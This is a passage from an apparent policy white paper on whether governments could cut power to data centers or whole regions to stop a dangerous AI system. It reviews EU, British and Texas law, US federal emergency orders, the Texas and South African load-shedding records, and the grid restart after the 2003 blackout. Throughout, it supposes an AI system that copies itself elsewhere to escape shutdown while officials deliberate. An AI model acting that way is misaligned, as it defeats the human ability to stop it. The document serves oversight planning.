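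A judge could order a data center's operator to shut down, or a utility to disconnect it. Colgan and colleagues prefer this route but concede that it takes time, during which the system might copy itself elsewhere. A court order to cut power to a whole region looks even less practical, because courts direct orders at parties who have done something wrong or who control the thing causing harm, and millions of households fit neither description. The white paper also criticizes current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

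### The European Union

In the EU, member countries and their grid operators decide whether to cut power. The EU's risk-preparedness regulation (2019/941) requires each country to name a responsible authority and prepare a plan for electricity crises. It defines a crisis as a significant electricity shortage, present or imminent, or a situation in which electricity cannot be supplied. The plan must explain when operators will manually disconnect customers and which categories of customer national law protects from disconnection. Governments can use non-market measures only when market measures have run out or would clearly make things worse.

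The network code on emergency and restoration, Regulation 2017/2196, sets the operating rules. Transmission operators can disconnect customers directly or tell distribution companies how much load to remove when lines are overloaded, voltage is low or a shortage endangers the frequency. They also keep a list of high-priority users with special terms for disconnection and reconnection. Under these rules, an operator could cut off a large area if the grid were in trouble, but not because a dangerous program was running on a stable grid.

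The risk-preparedness regulation provides for fair compensation between countries, so one that sends electricity to a neighbor in a crisis can expect payment. In an AI emergency, a European government would have to rely on its own national emergency law, which varies from country to country.

### Britain

Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that in September 2026 the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch. To cut off electricity, British ministers would therefore depend on general emergency law, which is in some ways better suited to the purpose than American law.

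The Electricity Supply Emergency Code is the plan for a long electricity shortage in Great Britain. The government would direct distribution companies to cut off groups of customers in rotation, normally for three hours at a time. The plan has 18 levels of increasing severity, and at the highest, every customer without protected status is cut off continuously, which is close to a regional disconnection. Protected sites include major hospitals, large airports and essential water, sewage and fuel installations. As a rule, a site qualifies only if it has its own high-voltage feed, because a company can't keep power on for one building on a shared feeder without also supplying its neighbors.

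Ministers need statutory power to carry out the code's procedure. The Energy Act 1976 lets them regulate or prohibit the production, supply and use of electricity. Unlike section 202(c), it expressly mentions prohibition. But an Order in Council (a formal decision by the monarch on ministers' advice) must first declare an actual or threatened emergency affecting fuel or electricity supplies. The Electricity Act 1989 lets ministers give companies directions in a civil emergency, but only one likely to disrupt electricity supplies. An AI system that didn't threaten fuel or electricity supplies would probably fall outside both Acts.

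The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has no such restriction. Its definition of an emergency includes an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare in one region, for example by causing loss of life or disrupting communications or health services. The King can then make emergency regulations on ministers' advice, or a senior minister can make them if going through the King would cause serious delay. With some exceptions, the regulations can do anything that an Act of Parliament could do. The Act's wording seems to allow regulations that order network companies to black out a region.

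Ministers would still have difficulty meeting the Act's safeguards. The need must be urgent, existing law must be inadequate or too slow, and the regulations must be proportionate to the emergency. Ministers would have to explain why cutting off millions of people was proportionate when they could disconnect the data centers alone. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations can allow officials to requisition or destroy property "with or without compensation," so businesses that lost money in the blackout would have no guaranteed right to compensation. Ministers didn't use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, for which Parliament passed a separate Act.

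## New rules for cutting power to data centers alone

Since 2025, American lawmakers and officials have been working on rules that would take data centers off the grid before households lose power. They are worried about shortages because data centers are growing faster than the power supply. The rules still matter for regional disconnection, because a government that could quickly cut off every data center in a region would have little reason to cut off the homes as well. Cutting off only the data centers in the example region would remove 2 GW of load instead of 12.

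### Texas Senate Bill 6

Texas Governor Greg Abbott signed Senate Bill 6 in June 2025, four years after the state's February 2021 grid failure. The law has three provisions on cutting large customers' power use, and they don't all cover the same sites.

Texas law includes some data centers in load shedding. The Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026) requires every utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to have a protocol for curtailing that customer while the grid is shedding load. The utility must arrange for any necessary equipment before the customer connects. According to a law firm's summary, Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, this applies to all non-critical customers at transmission voltage that connect after December 31, 2025. It therefore excludes data centers that connected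 earlier and those on local distribution lines.

ERCOT starts the process by ordering utilities to shed load, and the utilities can then include the data centers in their cuts. Nobody can invoke this provision when the grid has enough power, however dangerous a program in one of the data centers may be. If another law authorized the order, a utility could probably use the equipment for these cuts to disconnect a data center without cutting power to its neighbors.

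The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* also sets connection standards for new loads of 75 MW or more. Under these standards, ERCOT can have utilities require these customers either to run their backup generators or to curtail their load in a grid emergency. According to COMPASS (2025), a University of Texas guide to the law, ERCOT must set the trigger point in advance, give notice, and first use every other service it has except the reserves that steady the frequency. A site's generators count as backup only if they can supply at least half of its demand and can't export power to the grid.

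The two ways of complying, curtailing load and starting generators, have the same effect on the grid but very different effects on the computers. A 300 MW data center that curtails its load has to stop most of its machines. If it instead starts generators that can supply 150 MW, it can keep half of its machines running, and with larger generators it can run them all. The wording seems to leave this choice to the customer, and a company that earns money from its computers will usually prefer the generators.

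The third provision requires ERCOT to create a voluntary service in which customers of at least 75 MW agree to reduce their load or switch to backup power when needed. Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* notes that customers get at least 24 hours' notice and must then curtail throughout the energy emergency. A day's notice is reasonable for a heat wave, which forecasters can predict, but would be far too long for an AI system that might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

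The 75 MW threshold also leaves out smaller data centers. In the example region, 26 sites just above the threshold would account for nearly all of the 2 GW. But that load could instead be spread over a hundred 20 MW sites, and neither the backup provision nor the voluntary service would cover any of them. A dangerous system could easily be in one of them.

On March 12, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas voted to publish a draft of the connection standards (Boldt, 2026, *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update*). On June 18 it approved a framework under which ERCOT studies projects of 75 MW or more in batches instead of one by one. The framework includes a path for customers who let ERCOT curtail their power when local transmission lines are overloaded (American Public Power Association, 2026). ERCOT expected to tell first-batch applicants in August how it had classified their projects.

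A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection would generally fall outside this process, though it may still have to register with the commission. Neither a shutoff under Senate Bill 6 nor a regional disconnection would cut its power.

### Orders to run on backup power

The Department of Energy has found a faster way to take data centers off the grid in the PJM region, which covers 13 states and Washington, D.C., and has about 67 million people. It uses section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the emergency power that the Campbell coal plant case later tested. On January 26, 2026, the department authorized PJM to order the use of backup generators at data centers and other large customers, according to its *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM could do so only as a last resort, just before or during an Energy Emergency Alert 3, the highest level, when operators are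 cutting power to some customers or are about to.

More orders followed as the weather got hotter. One ran from May 18 to 20, and one from the end of June 30 to the end of July 3. The Department of Energy issued another order on July 14 that also told PJM to run specified power plants. PJM can call on transmission owners and local utilities to help carry out these orders.

The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), the May order, rests on the usual grounds of high demand and short supply. The Secretary addressed it to the backup generators as well as to PJM, so their owners had to comply too. Unlike the Campbell orders, these orders lasted only days and had the support of the grid operator, PJM, which had asked for each one.

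In May, PJM wanted to direct data centers with backup generators to "rely on power generated by those facilities" and so avoid rolling blackouts, as quoted in E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. The headline refers only to grid power. Each site switches its load to its own generators, which reduces demand on the grid while the computers keep running. If all the data centers in the example region did this, the region might not lose any computing, and operators could avoid cutting off about 2 million people at a time, assuming that the other customers' 10 GW is spread evenly over the population.

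The order does almost the reverse of what a government would want in an AI emergency. It takes the site off the grid after its generators are running, which removes any chance that they fail to start when the grid supply stops. The one possible advantage is that a site that had run on its generators for three days might have less fuel left for a real cutoff, but its owner could order more while roads, pumps and telephones still worked.

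The orders show that the federal government can act quickly on a grid operator's request. In January, PJM received its order the day it applied. It waited one day in May and July, and three days in June. But PJM and the department had prepared. PJM's *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (2026), the June application, responds to a letter the Secretary sent on January 22 and covers both standby generators and battery storage. Everyone also agreed on what the emergency was. Officials trying to stop an AI system would have no standard application to copy, and they might spend the first day arguing over whether the system was dangerous.

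Pollution is the main objection to these orders so far. The Center for Progressive Reform (2026) argues that repeated use of highly polluting backup generators will harm the health of people nearby and add to greenhouse gas emissions. It notes that Duke Energy in North Carolina and ERCOT have received similar orders. Texas's Senate Bill 6 doesn't allow customers to break emissions limits, so some generators might have to stop once they reach theirs, but federal orders under Section 202(c) excuse such breaches, which would let the computers run longer.

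### The regulators' answer to PJM

PJM also filed a proposed permanent rule with FERC on August 13, 2026. According to *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), from June 1, 2027, the rule would have made new data centers of 50 MW or more the first to lose power when supplies were tight, unless they had arranged new generating capacity of their own. PJM's most recent capacity auction, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year, had fallen 6,831 MW short of what PJM needed for 2028/29.

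In December 2025, FERC found PJM's rules for data centers located beside power plants too unclear and told it to write new ones. The National Law Review describes one result, an interim service that lets sites still waiting for grid upgrades connect sooner if they agree to be curtailed before a system emergency. RTO Insider's *FERC Denies IMM Complaint* reports that in March 2026 FERC declined to rule that PJM could turn large customers away, denying a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, which watches the market for abuses. On June 18, FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or revise their rules for connecting large loads, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* (2026).

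On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan, objecting that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Most data centers buy their electricity at retail, which the states regulate. FERC wrote in its order, which Gayed quotes, that PJM's plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed." FERC did accept a definition of a large load as 50 MW or more and a registry of such loads, which took effect on October 12. PJM can file a new plan.

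The decision leaves the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). This makes it hard to establish a standing authority to cut off data centers across the region. Texas could pass one law because most of the state has a single grid operator that answers to state regulators. In the PJM region, the same result might take laws from 13 states and the District of Columbia, and an AI system could still run in any state that had not yet passed its law.

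This outcome is somewhat odd, because the Department of Energy had already let PJM single out data centers several times that year. The legal difference may be in what the orders require. Section 202(c) expressly allows the Secretary to require generation, and a site that generates all its own power stops drawing from the grid without being disconnected. That reasoning supports orders to run generators but not orders to switch them off.

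The registry may be the most useful part for an AI emergency, because officials can't disconnect a site they don't know about. PJM will now have a list of large sites. In Texas, customers must disclose their backup generators to their utilities, which pass the information to ERCOT. Neither arrangement is designed to identify which AI models run at a site, so officials would still need the kind of disclosure that supporters of electricity controls have proposed.

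PJM and other grid operators sent FERC their new proposals in November. PJM wants to study new power plants and large loads together in a one-year review, while others emphasized flexible loads and rules for customers who bring their own capacity (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

| Measure | Trigger | Who gives the order | What loses grid power | Does it stop backup power? |
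|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas load-shedding rule | The grid is shedding load | ERCOT, through the utility | Non-critical transmission-voltage customers connected after 2025 | No |
| Texas backup rule | A grid emergency, after nearly all other services | ERCOT, through the utility | New loads of 75 MW or more | No, the customer may use it to comply |
| Texas voluntary service | An energy emergency, with 24 hours' notice | ERCOT | Customers of 75 MW or more that sign up | No, the customer may use it to comply |
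| Energy Department's PJM orders | A shortage that threatens blackouts | PJM, with the department's authorization | Data centers and other sites with backup generators | No, the order requires it |
| PJM's rejected plan | Tight supplies | PJM | New loads of 50 MW or more without new capacity of their own | No |

All of these measures also give companies a reason to own generators. A data center that can run without the grid can connect sooner or lose less work in a shortage, and in Texas it can avoid most of the process by never connecting. This helps households in a heat wave, but over time it would increase the share of computing that keeps running through a regional blackout. If backup power in the example region rose from 50 to 90 percent of data center demand, cutting off all 12 GW would immediately stop 0.2 GW of computing instead of 1 GW, while other customers would still lose 10 GW.

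### A shutdown power written for AI

British parliamentarians have proposed legal authority to shut down data centers in an AI emergency, rather than in an electricity shortage. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed a shutdown amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, introduced a version in the House of Lords. The proposal includes duties for operators and a way to appeal. In September 2026, the government rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

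A law can require a data center's operator to leave its generators off. An order to a utility can't do this, because the utility controls only the breaker outside the data center. The law could also direct the utility to open that breaker at the same time, in case the operator fails to act. A site whose operator didn't comply could then run only until its batteries and fuel ran out.

The usefulness of such a law would depend on how it defined an emergency. If ministers had to wait for proof of serious harm, the AI system might spread before they could act, but letting them act on suspicion could lead them to shut down a business by mistake or because they disliked it. An appeal that suspended the order would also give the system time to move. An appeal heard after the shutdown would come too late to prevent the operator's losses, so the law would probably need to provide compensation for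 mistaken shutdowns.

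## How operators carry out planned power cuts: Texas and South Africa

An order to black out a region would go to the control rooms that already carry out load shedding, whatever law the government relied on. Texas and South Africa have unusually full records of load shedding. Texas shed load for nearly three days in February 2021, and South Africa did so on and off for more than 17 years.

### From the order to the feeder

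The grid operator divides the cut among the utilities, usually by their share of the load. Much of this happens in advance. At NPEC, a small electric cooperative in the Southwest Power Pool, the *Emergency Load Curtailment* procedure has the cooperative's share of any cut entered into a control system each January, so nobody has to calculate it during an emergency.

Each utility then chooses which feeders to cut. It tries to spare those that serve critical customers, which in Texas include hospitals, police and fire stations, waterworks and homes with life-sustaining equipment. It also tries to spare feeders with relays that disconnect customers automatically, in about half a second, when the frequency falls too far, because a feeder that is already off can't contribute to an automatic cut. According to FERC and NERC, the relays in Texas must remove at least 5 percent of the load at 59.3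 Hz, 15 percent at 58.9 Hz and 25 percent at 58.5 Hz.

*NRS 048-9:2023 Edition 3* (2024), the load-shedding code approved by South Africa's energy regulator, NERSA, ranks exemption last among the ways to treat critical customers, because sparing a feeder for a hospital means cutting the others more often. The preferred options are to let these customers reduce their own load, cut them off at a less harmful time of day or have them install backup power. Data centers have their own clause in the code's chapter on critical loads, alongside hospitals, water and sewage.

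The South African code gives utilities 30 minutes to complete an ordered cut, and gives large customers who have agreed to reduce their own use up to two hours. If there isn't time for either, the national control room opens breakers itself, possibly disconnecting "large areas at high voltage levels." Operators therefore already plan for something like a sudden regional disconnection to save the rest of the grid.

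A utility rotates outages by reconnecting one group of feeders as it disconnects the next. Reconnection can go wrong because refrigerators, water heaters and heating all start together, and a feeder may briefly draw far more power than it did before the cut. South African schedules typically add 30 minutes for switching to each two-hour outage. A fault during switching can leave an area without power long after its scheduled outage ends.

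### Forty minutes in Texas

On Sunday, February 14, 2021, an Arctic front raised demand in ERCOT's area to a winter record of 69,871 MW, while ice and a shortage of gas were already shutting down power plants. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021), a University of Texas inquiry, finds that every type of plant failed to some extent. Between noon on Sunday and noon on Monday, another 13,000 MW of gas-fired capacity went offline, along with 8,600 MW of wind, coal, nuclear and solar. These figures are for rated capacity, which overstates the loss of wind and solar power. ERCOT's most extreme winter planning scenario had underestimated demand by about 9,600 MW.

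ERCOT had little outside help because its grid can import only about 1,220 MW. The two grid operators to its north and east were importing nearly 13,000 MW between them. They also had to shed load, but only for a few hours.

FERC and NERC reconstructed ERCOT's response minute by minute. At 12:15 a.m. on Monday, ERCOT called for 847 MW of cuts from customers who had agreed to reduce their use in an emergency. It ordered the first forced cut at 1:20, and grid frequency was back at 60 Hz within six minutes. Between 1:35 and 1:49, plants supplying more than 3,200 MW failed or reduced their output.

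| Time on February 15 | New cut ordered | Total ordered | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | 3,000 MW | 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:55 a.m. | 3,500 MW | 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | 2,000 MW | 10,500 MW | Rising, and above 60 Hz by 2:02 |

At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. Texas power plants may disconnect after nine minutes at that level to protect their turbines, and relays would have disconnected about 17,000 MW of plants at that point. The frequency stayed below the limit for four minutes and 23 seconds. Its lowest point was 59.304 Hz, just above the first setting for automatic power cuts but close enough that relays disconnected about 276 MW of customers.

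Part of the danger came from the delay between an order and its effect. By 1:54 ERCOT had ordered cuts of 5,000 MW, but the load had fallen by only about 2,700 MW since the first order. Utilities were still opening breakers while more plants failed.

King and colleagues conclude that the grid was within minutes of a much more serious blackout, possibly a complete one. FERC and NERC agree that a total collapse was possible but leave open how far it would have spread. Automatic load shedding might have stopped the fall in frequency, or it might have made the voltage or frequency jump, tripping more plants. Recovering from a collapse would have been hard because some of the plants that ERCOT was counting on for a black start had failed too.

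### Why the outages stopped rotating

The grid was stable by 2:30 a.m., but load shedding later increased, and by Monday evening ERCOT had 20,000 MW disconnected. It canceled the last load-shedding orders early on Thursday, February 18, after more than 70 hours, and returned to normal operations on Friday. More than 4.5 million Texans lost power, some for up to four days, and at least 210 people died in the storm.

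Utilities had planned to rotate the outages, but many couldn't because the required cut was too large for the feeders available. If a utility must cut a share *S* of its load, and the feeders it is willing to cut carry a share *E*, each of those feeders must be off for a fraction *S*/*E* of the time. Suppose that critical feeders carry 30 percent of a utility's load and feeders with automatic relays carry 25 percent, leaving 45 percent for rotation. A 5 percent cut keeps each available feeder off for about 2 hours and 40 minutes a day. A 26 percent cut, roughly what 20,000 MW represented in Texas, keeps it off for almost 14 hours.

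If critical feeders carried 50 percent instead, only 25 percent would be left, which is less than the cut. The utility could not rotate the outages, and the same customers would stay without power until the emergency ended.

The percentages for critical feeders are invented, but this is essentially what happened in parts of Texas. Utilities had planned for much smaller cuts, and some had to use feeders they were holding back for automatic load shedding, which reduced their protection against another fall in frequency. The American Public Power Association's *Electric System Load Shedding* describes how Austin's utility, Austin Energy, had a well-maintained, two-tier list of critical customers before the storm but still had to change its procedures during it. Denton, a city north of Dallas, lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

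Ice also brought down power lines, so load shedding didn't cause every long outage. Crews had to reconnect some customers by hand even after ERCOT allowed the utilities to restore everyone.

### Cutting off the fuel supply

Some of the circuits that utilities disconnected powered gas wells and processing plants that supplied gas to power stations. Disconnecting them risked reducing generation while grid operators were trying to cut demand to match it. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they surveyed weren't on any list of critical customers. Facility operators had to request that status, and many hadn't. ERCOT didn't anticipate the problem, partly because it doesn't choose which circuits to disconnect.

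King and colleagues report that Oncor, a large Texas utility, had 35 gas facilities on its protected list when the emergency began and added 168 more before it ended. They also found 67 electricity meters in the fuel supply chain enrolled in the program that ERCOT called on at 12:15 a.m. Their owners had volunteered to lose power in such emergencies, when power stations needed their gas.

Nobody knows how much gas production was lost because of these power cuts. Freezing weather had begun to reduce production about a week before the first forced cut. According to FERC and NERC, power outages account for 18 percent of the fall in production on February 14, when load shedding had barely begun, and 21.5 percent on February 17. The small difference suggests that the storm caused more of the loss than the operators' cuts did. But the total loss grew over those days, so the amount of gas lost to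 power outages grew by more than the percentages show.

Texas responded with Senate Bill 3, which requires state agencies to map the electricity supply chain and write rules for designating gas facilities as critical. It is separate from Senate Bill 6, a later law on large electricity users.

Operators who disconnected a whole region could not spare individual gas facilities. Every facility there without its own generator would stop, even if it was on a list of protected sites, and some of these facilities might supply power stations hundreds of miles away. A government that wanted to keep power on elsewhere in the country would need to map those supply links before it drew the region's boundary.

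### South Africa's numbered stages

South Africa's load shedding came from a long shortage of generating capacity rather than a storm. Officials and analysts warned in 1998 that Eskom, the state-owned utility, would run out of spare capacity by 2007 unless the government acted, and load shedding began late that year. Old coal plants broke down often, new ones opened late, and corruption, theft and sabotage made the shortage worse. In December 2022 the government announced it would send soldiers to guard four power stations.

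Eskom announces the severity of a cut as a numbered stage, and for years each stage added roughly 1,000 MW to the cut. The first national code, in 2010, went up to Stage 4, according to BusinessTech's *South Africa now has 16 stages of load shedding*. Eskom needed Stage 6 for the first time in December 2019, and the working group that writes the code started to consider higher stages.

The 2024 edition of South Africa's load-shedding code has 16 stages. Polity's *Stage 16 loadshedding code seeks to reduce human error* (2024) gives the regulator's figures for Stages 8 and 16. They fit a rule in which Stage *n* removes 5*n* percent of demand and leaves each scheduled area without power for 2*n* hours in every 32. At Stage 8, which Eskom had never used when the code came out, scheduled areas have no power half the time. At Stage 16 they have no power at any time, and 80 percent of demand goes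 unmet. The other 20 percent presumably belongs to large customers and others outside the rotation.

Stage 16 is as close to a written procedure for regional disconnection as the highest level of Britain's emergency code is. The regulator called it highly unlikely. The written plan was meant to prevent a grid collapse, which could take weeks to repair, and to leave operators less to improvise under pressure. Nobody has tried it, so it is evidence of planning but not of how such a cut would go.

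### Living with a timetable

Most South Africans could look up the stage and their area's schedule to find out when their power would go off. An outage typically lasted two to four hours. People cooked and charged their phones beforehand, shops bought generators, and households that could afford it installed batteries that could last through an outage. By July 2024, the country had about 5,800 MW of rooftop solar panels, nearly as much as Eskom would shed at the old Stage 6, though the panels produce nothing at night.

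This adaptation made each cut less harmful but also less complete. A house with solar panels and a battery still has power when the operator switches off its feeder, and so does a data center with generators. A government that cut power to stop computers would probably leave more of them running in a region that had lived through years of outages.

Repeated switching also caused problems that wouldn't show up in a single short outage. Surges and sudden heavy demand damaged appliances, transformers and cables, and repair crews fell behind. Thieves can strip copper from a dead line with less risk of electrocution, and municipal utilities often complained of cable theft during the cuts. A region-wide blackout would leave every line dead at once and turn off alarms and streetlights.

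Eskom last shed load on May 16, 2025. It was able to stop because unplanned outages at power plants fell from an average of 16,167 MW to 9,092 MW over three years, according to *Eskom turns to sustaining gains* (2026) from SAnews, the government's news agency. By November 30, 2026, the country had gone more than 560 days without load shedding and had about 6,600 MW of spare capacity, by Eskom's count (SAnews' *Eskom surpasses 560 days without load shedding* (2026)).

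Eskom still carries out a smaller kind of power cut, called load reduction, in neighborhoods where illegal connections overload the equipment. SAnews' *Eskom makes strides towards ending load reduction* (2026) reports that the number of affected customers has fallen from 1.69 million to 102,551, and Eskom hopes to end the practice by 2027. Load reduction is a useful precedent because Eskom singles out areas even though the country has electricity to spare, but its purpose is still to protect the electrical network.

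### What a regional disconnection could borrow

Operators have the switches to cut power to a region, and they can use them quickly. Fifty-five minutes after ERCOT's first order, the load in Texas had fallen by 10,745 MW, close to the example region's 12 GW. At that pace, utilities could black out the region in about an hour, far less than the six hours that ERCOT's rule of 30 minutes per block implies.

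That pace was safe in Texas only because power plants were failing at the same time, so each cut brought supply and demand closer together. Even then, the operators cut slightly too much, which raised the frequency to 60.094 Hz, and by 2:30 a.m. ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 MW. On a healthy grid, the frequency would start to rise as soon as operators cut the first block of demand.

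A poorly managed power cut may also cause plants to shut down. King and colleagues found that eight units, with up to 1,800 MW between them, shut down in the early hours of February 15. The shutdowns were attributed to the grid's frequency, but it had never reached the level at which the units' protective relays should have acted. Rapid changes in boiler and exhaust pressure had triggered other safety systems. Some large units need days to cool before they can restart, so a poorly managed disconnection could leave the surrounding grid without plants it needs.

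The existing chain of command would also work for a regional shutdown. Utilities know how to open breakers to cut the number of megawatts they are ordered to, and they rehearse it. The grid operator for much of the central United States practices load-shedding instructions with its local utilities every month. ERCOT canceled its load-shedding drills for the winter of 2020 because of the pandemic. But these exercises are for removing only part of the load, and a control room that had drilled for years might never have practiced turning off a hospital's feeder.

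Utilities plan mostly for what to leave on. Even at the worst point in Texas, they still supplied about three-quarters of the load. People could drive to a heated building or a relative's house, and hospitals on protected feeders could take patients from elsewhere. In a regional disconnection, that help would be outside the region, and every hospital inside it would depend on its generators at once.

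A bigger difference is how long each area goes without power. Load shedding can go on for months under the South African code, but power returns to each area between cuts for long enough to pump water and recharge phones. The exception is Stage 16, which the country has never experienced. A South African household battery that covers a two-hour outage would run out on the first evening of a regional blackout.

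Operators cutting power to stop an AI system would also have no way of knowing when to end the outage. They end load shedding when generation catches up with demand, which they can measure in megawatts, but they have no such measure of whether an AI system is gone. Utilities therefore couldn't publish a timetable, and families and hospitals wouldn't know how long their fuel had to last.

Restoring power to a whole region would also differ from ending ordinary load shedding. After ordinary load shedding, a utility closes a breaker to reconnect the feeder to a live grid that is already supplying neighboring feeders. After days without power, a whole region's heating, refrigeration and pumps would all start at once if reconnected together. Operators would have to reconnect customers in small blocks and add generation to match each one, beginning with a line from a neighboring grid if one was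 still running.

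## How a dead grid is restarted: the 2003 blackout in North America

Most power plants can't start without outside electricity. A coal plant, for example, has to run pumps, fans and air compressors before it can generate, and it normally draws that power from the grid. Restarting a dead grid, called a black start, therefore has to begin with the few plants that can start on their own. Much of what is publicly known about black starts comes from the blackout of August 14, 2003, when about 50 million people in eight U.S. states and Ontario lost power.

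### The steps of a black start

Operators begin by opening breakers. Many breakers stay closed when the voltage disappears, so the first generator to restart would have to supply every customer still connected to its line, and would probably trip. Ontario's operators had to open more than 2,000 breakers in 2003, according to *August 2003 Blackout* (2004), a review by the Independent Electricity Market Operator, which then ran the province's grid. Some companies didn't open theirs until someone phoned them, which delayed the work.

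Next, operators start a plant that needs no outside power to start. Hydroelectric plants work well because opening a water gate takes little energy, and some gas turbines can start from a small diesel generator. A 2018 FERC and NERC review of nine utilities found that the utilities also used coal and gas steam plants, but not wind or solar, because wind and solar output varies, according to Utility Dive. In 2003, New York's grid operator, NYISO, ordered the Blenheim-Gilboa hydroelectric plant to begin a black start at 4:27 p.m., about 15 minutes after the grid broke up, according to NYISO's *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005).

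The first plant then energizes a line to a larger plant. Voltage rises on a long line that carries almost no current, so operators connect some customers to hold it down. Those customers get power early mainly because they live near the line. Ontario's restoration plan put nuclear sites first, then equipment inside power stations and substations, then the utilities' own telecommunications. Ordinary customers came fourth, and at that stage operators connected only as many as they needed to control the voltage and steady the generators.

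A small grid can take on load only in small blocks, because a large block would drag the frequency down. As an invented example, suppose operators limit each block to 5 percent of the load already connected and add one every ten minutes, and generation keeps up. Growing from 200 MW to the example region's 12,000 MW then takes 84 steps, since 1.05 to the power of 84 is about 60, and those steps take 14 hours. The first few hundred megawatts take so much of that time because the early blocks are small. The first is 10 MW, while the last is nearly 600 MW.

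Operators save time by building several islands at once. Ontario's islands followed four main routes. Long Island's utility built four islands of several hundred megawatts each, merged them, and connected them to the rest of the state's grid at 5:12 the next morning.

Before two islands can join, their frequency and voltage have to match, and their alternating currents have to rise and fall together. Connecting a generator at the wrong moment can damage its shaft and put it out of service for months. Technicians watch a synchroscope, a dial whose hand stands still at twelve o'clock when the two sides match. New York's first attempt to rejoin PJM's grid, at 6:02 p.m., failed because the frequencies were too far apart. At 6:52 they were close enough for an automatic relay in the west of the state to close a line, but nobody working on the problem noticed. When a technician at the Ramapo substation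 prepared to close another line at 7:06, the hand was already at twelve because the two grids were already connected.

### Surging load and dying batteries

When power is restored, the surge in demand can be much larger after a long outage than after ordinary load shedding. Suppose 1,000 houses each have a 3-kilowatt air conditioner. Normally about a third of them are running at any moment, and together they draw about 1,000 kilowatts. After a long outage on a hot day every house is warm, so all the air conditioners start together and draw 3,000 kilowatts. Their motors also take a much larger current for the first moments after they start. An operator who reconnects a feeder that used to draw 10 MW may therefore have to supply 20 or 30 MW, and has to keep generation in reserve for it until the air conditioners are running at different times again.

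Waiting is risky too, because during a blackout substations rely on batteries to power the relays, the breaker controls and the links that let operators monitor and control the equipment remotely. When the batteries run down, someone has to drive to the substation. The Independent Electricity Market Operator described its staff as "essentially in a race" to restore power to these sites before that happened.

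About 89 minutes into the blackout, a standby generator failed at a central control center, and operators lost remote control of more than half of Ontario's transmission stations until crews arrived. Operating the switches by hand sometimes disabled the devices that check whether two islands match. Elsewhere in Ontario, a maintenance crew restarted a generator just before it lost the stored pressure needed to operate its controls.

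Restoration also required thousands of telephone conversations. Heavy use caused most of the problems with mobile service, though some transmitters also lost power, according to the Electricity Forum's *Remembering the blackout of 2003*. The Independent Electricity Market Operator's *August 14 Blackout Significant Restoration Milestones* (2003) shows that Ontario's operators began extending a line toward Ottawa at 6:40 p.m. specifically to restore critical telecommunications sites. A regional disconnection of several days would outlast nearly every battery. Utilities would have to bring generators to the substations beforehand or plan to restart the substations by hand.

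### From three lines in Ohio to 61,800 megawatts

The blackout began with ordinary faults in the area served by FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio. A power plant near Cleveland tripped at 1:31 p.m. At 2:14 the control room's alarm software failed, and operators took more than 90 minutes to suspect that it had, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004). Between 3:05 and 3:42, three high-voltage lines supplying Cleveland touched trees and tripped, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't notice.

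Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Sixteen smaller lines failed within half an hour, and at 4:05:57 an overloaded line called Sammis–Star tripped. People could still have acted until then, but the failures that followed came too fast, as power that had been reaching Ohio from the south shifted to other routes around Lake Erie. At 4:10:38 more than 3,500 MW surged from PJM's area through New York and Ontario toward Michigan. Relays treated the surge as a fault and disconnected the lines between New York and its neighbors within seconds, then split New York itself in two.

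The eastern half, including New York City, was short nearly 7,000 MW of generation. Automatic load shedding worked as intended but couldn't make up the difference, and by about 4:20 almost everyone in that half had lost power. The western half survived with about 5,700 MW of load, supported largely by the hydroelectric plants at Niagara Falls and on the St. Lawrence River.

The blackout cut off 61,800 MW of load, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The two governments set up the task force the day after the blackout, and it concluded that the blackout was preventable.

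### Why some areas waited for days

New York City had all its power back in just under 29 hours, according to Fox News' *Cities Climb Back From Blackout of 2003*. Secure the Grid's *2003 Great Northeast Blackout* (2019) gives the figures for the city's utility, Con Edison. The Southeast Missourian's *A state-by-state breakdown of the effects of the blackout* describes the situation in Ohio and New Jersey on Friday, August 15. Detroit's utility warned that some customers might wait until Sunday evening for power, according to ENR's *Utilities Fight to Return Power to the People After Largest Blackout Ever*.

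| Area | What went off on Thursday | When power returned |
|---|---|---|
| New York City and Westchester County | 11,202 MW, 3.1 million customers | All by 9:03 p.m. Friday |
| New York State, including the city | 22,984 MW | 40 percent by midnight Thursday, 64 percent by 8 a.m. Friday, all by 10:30 p.m. |
| Ontario | About 23,000 MW | A basic grid by 5:20 a.m. Friday, most customers by about 10 p.m. |
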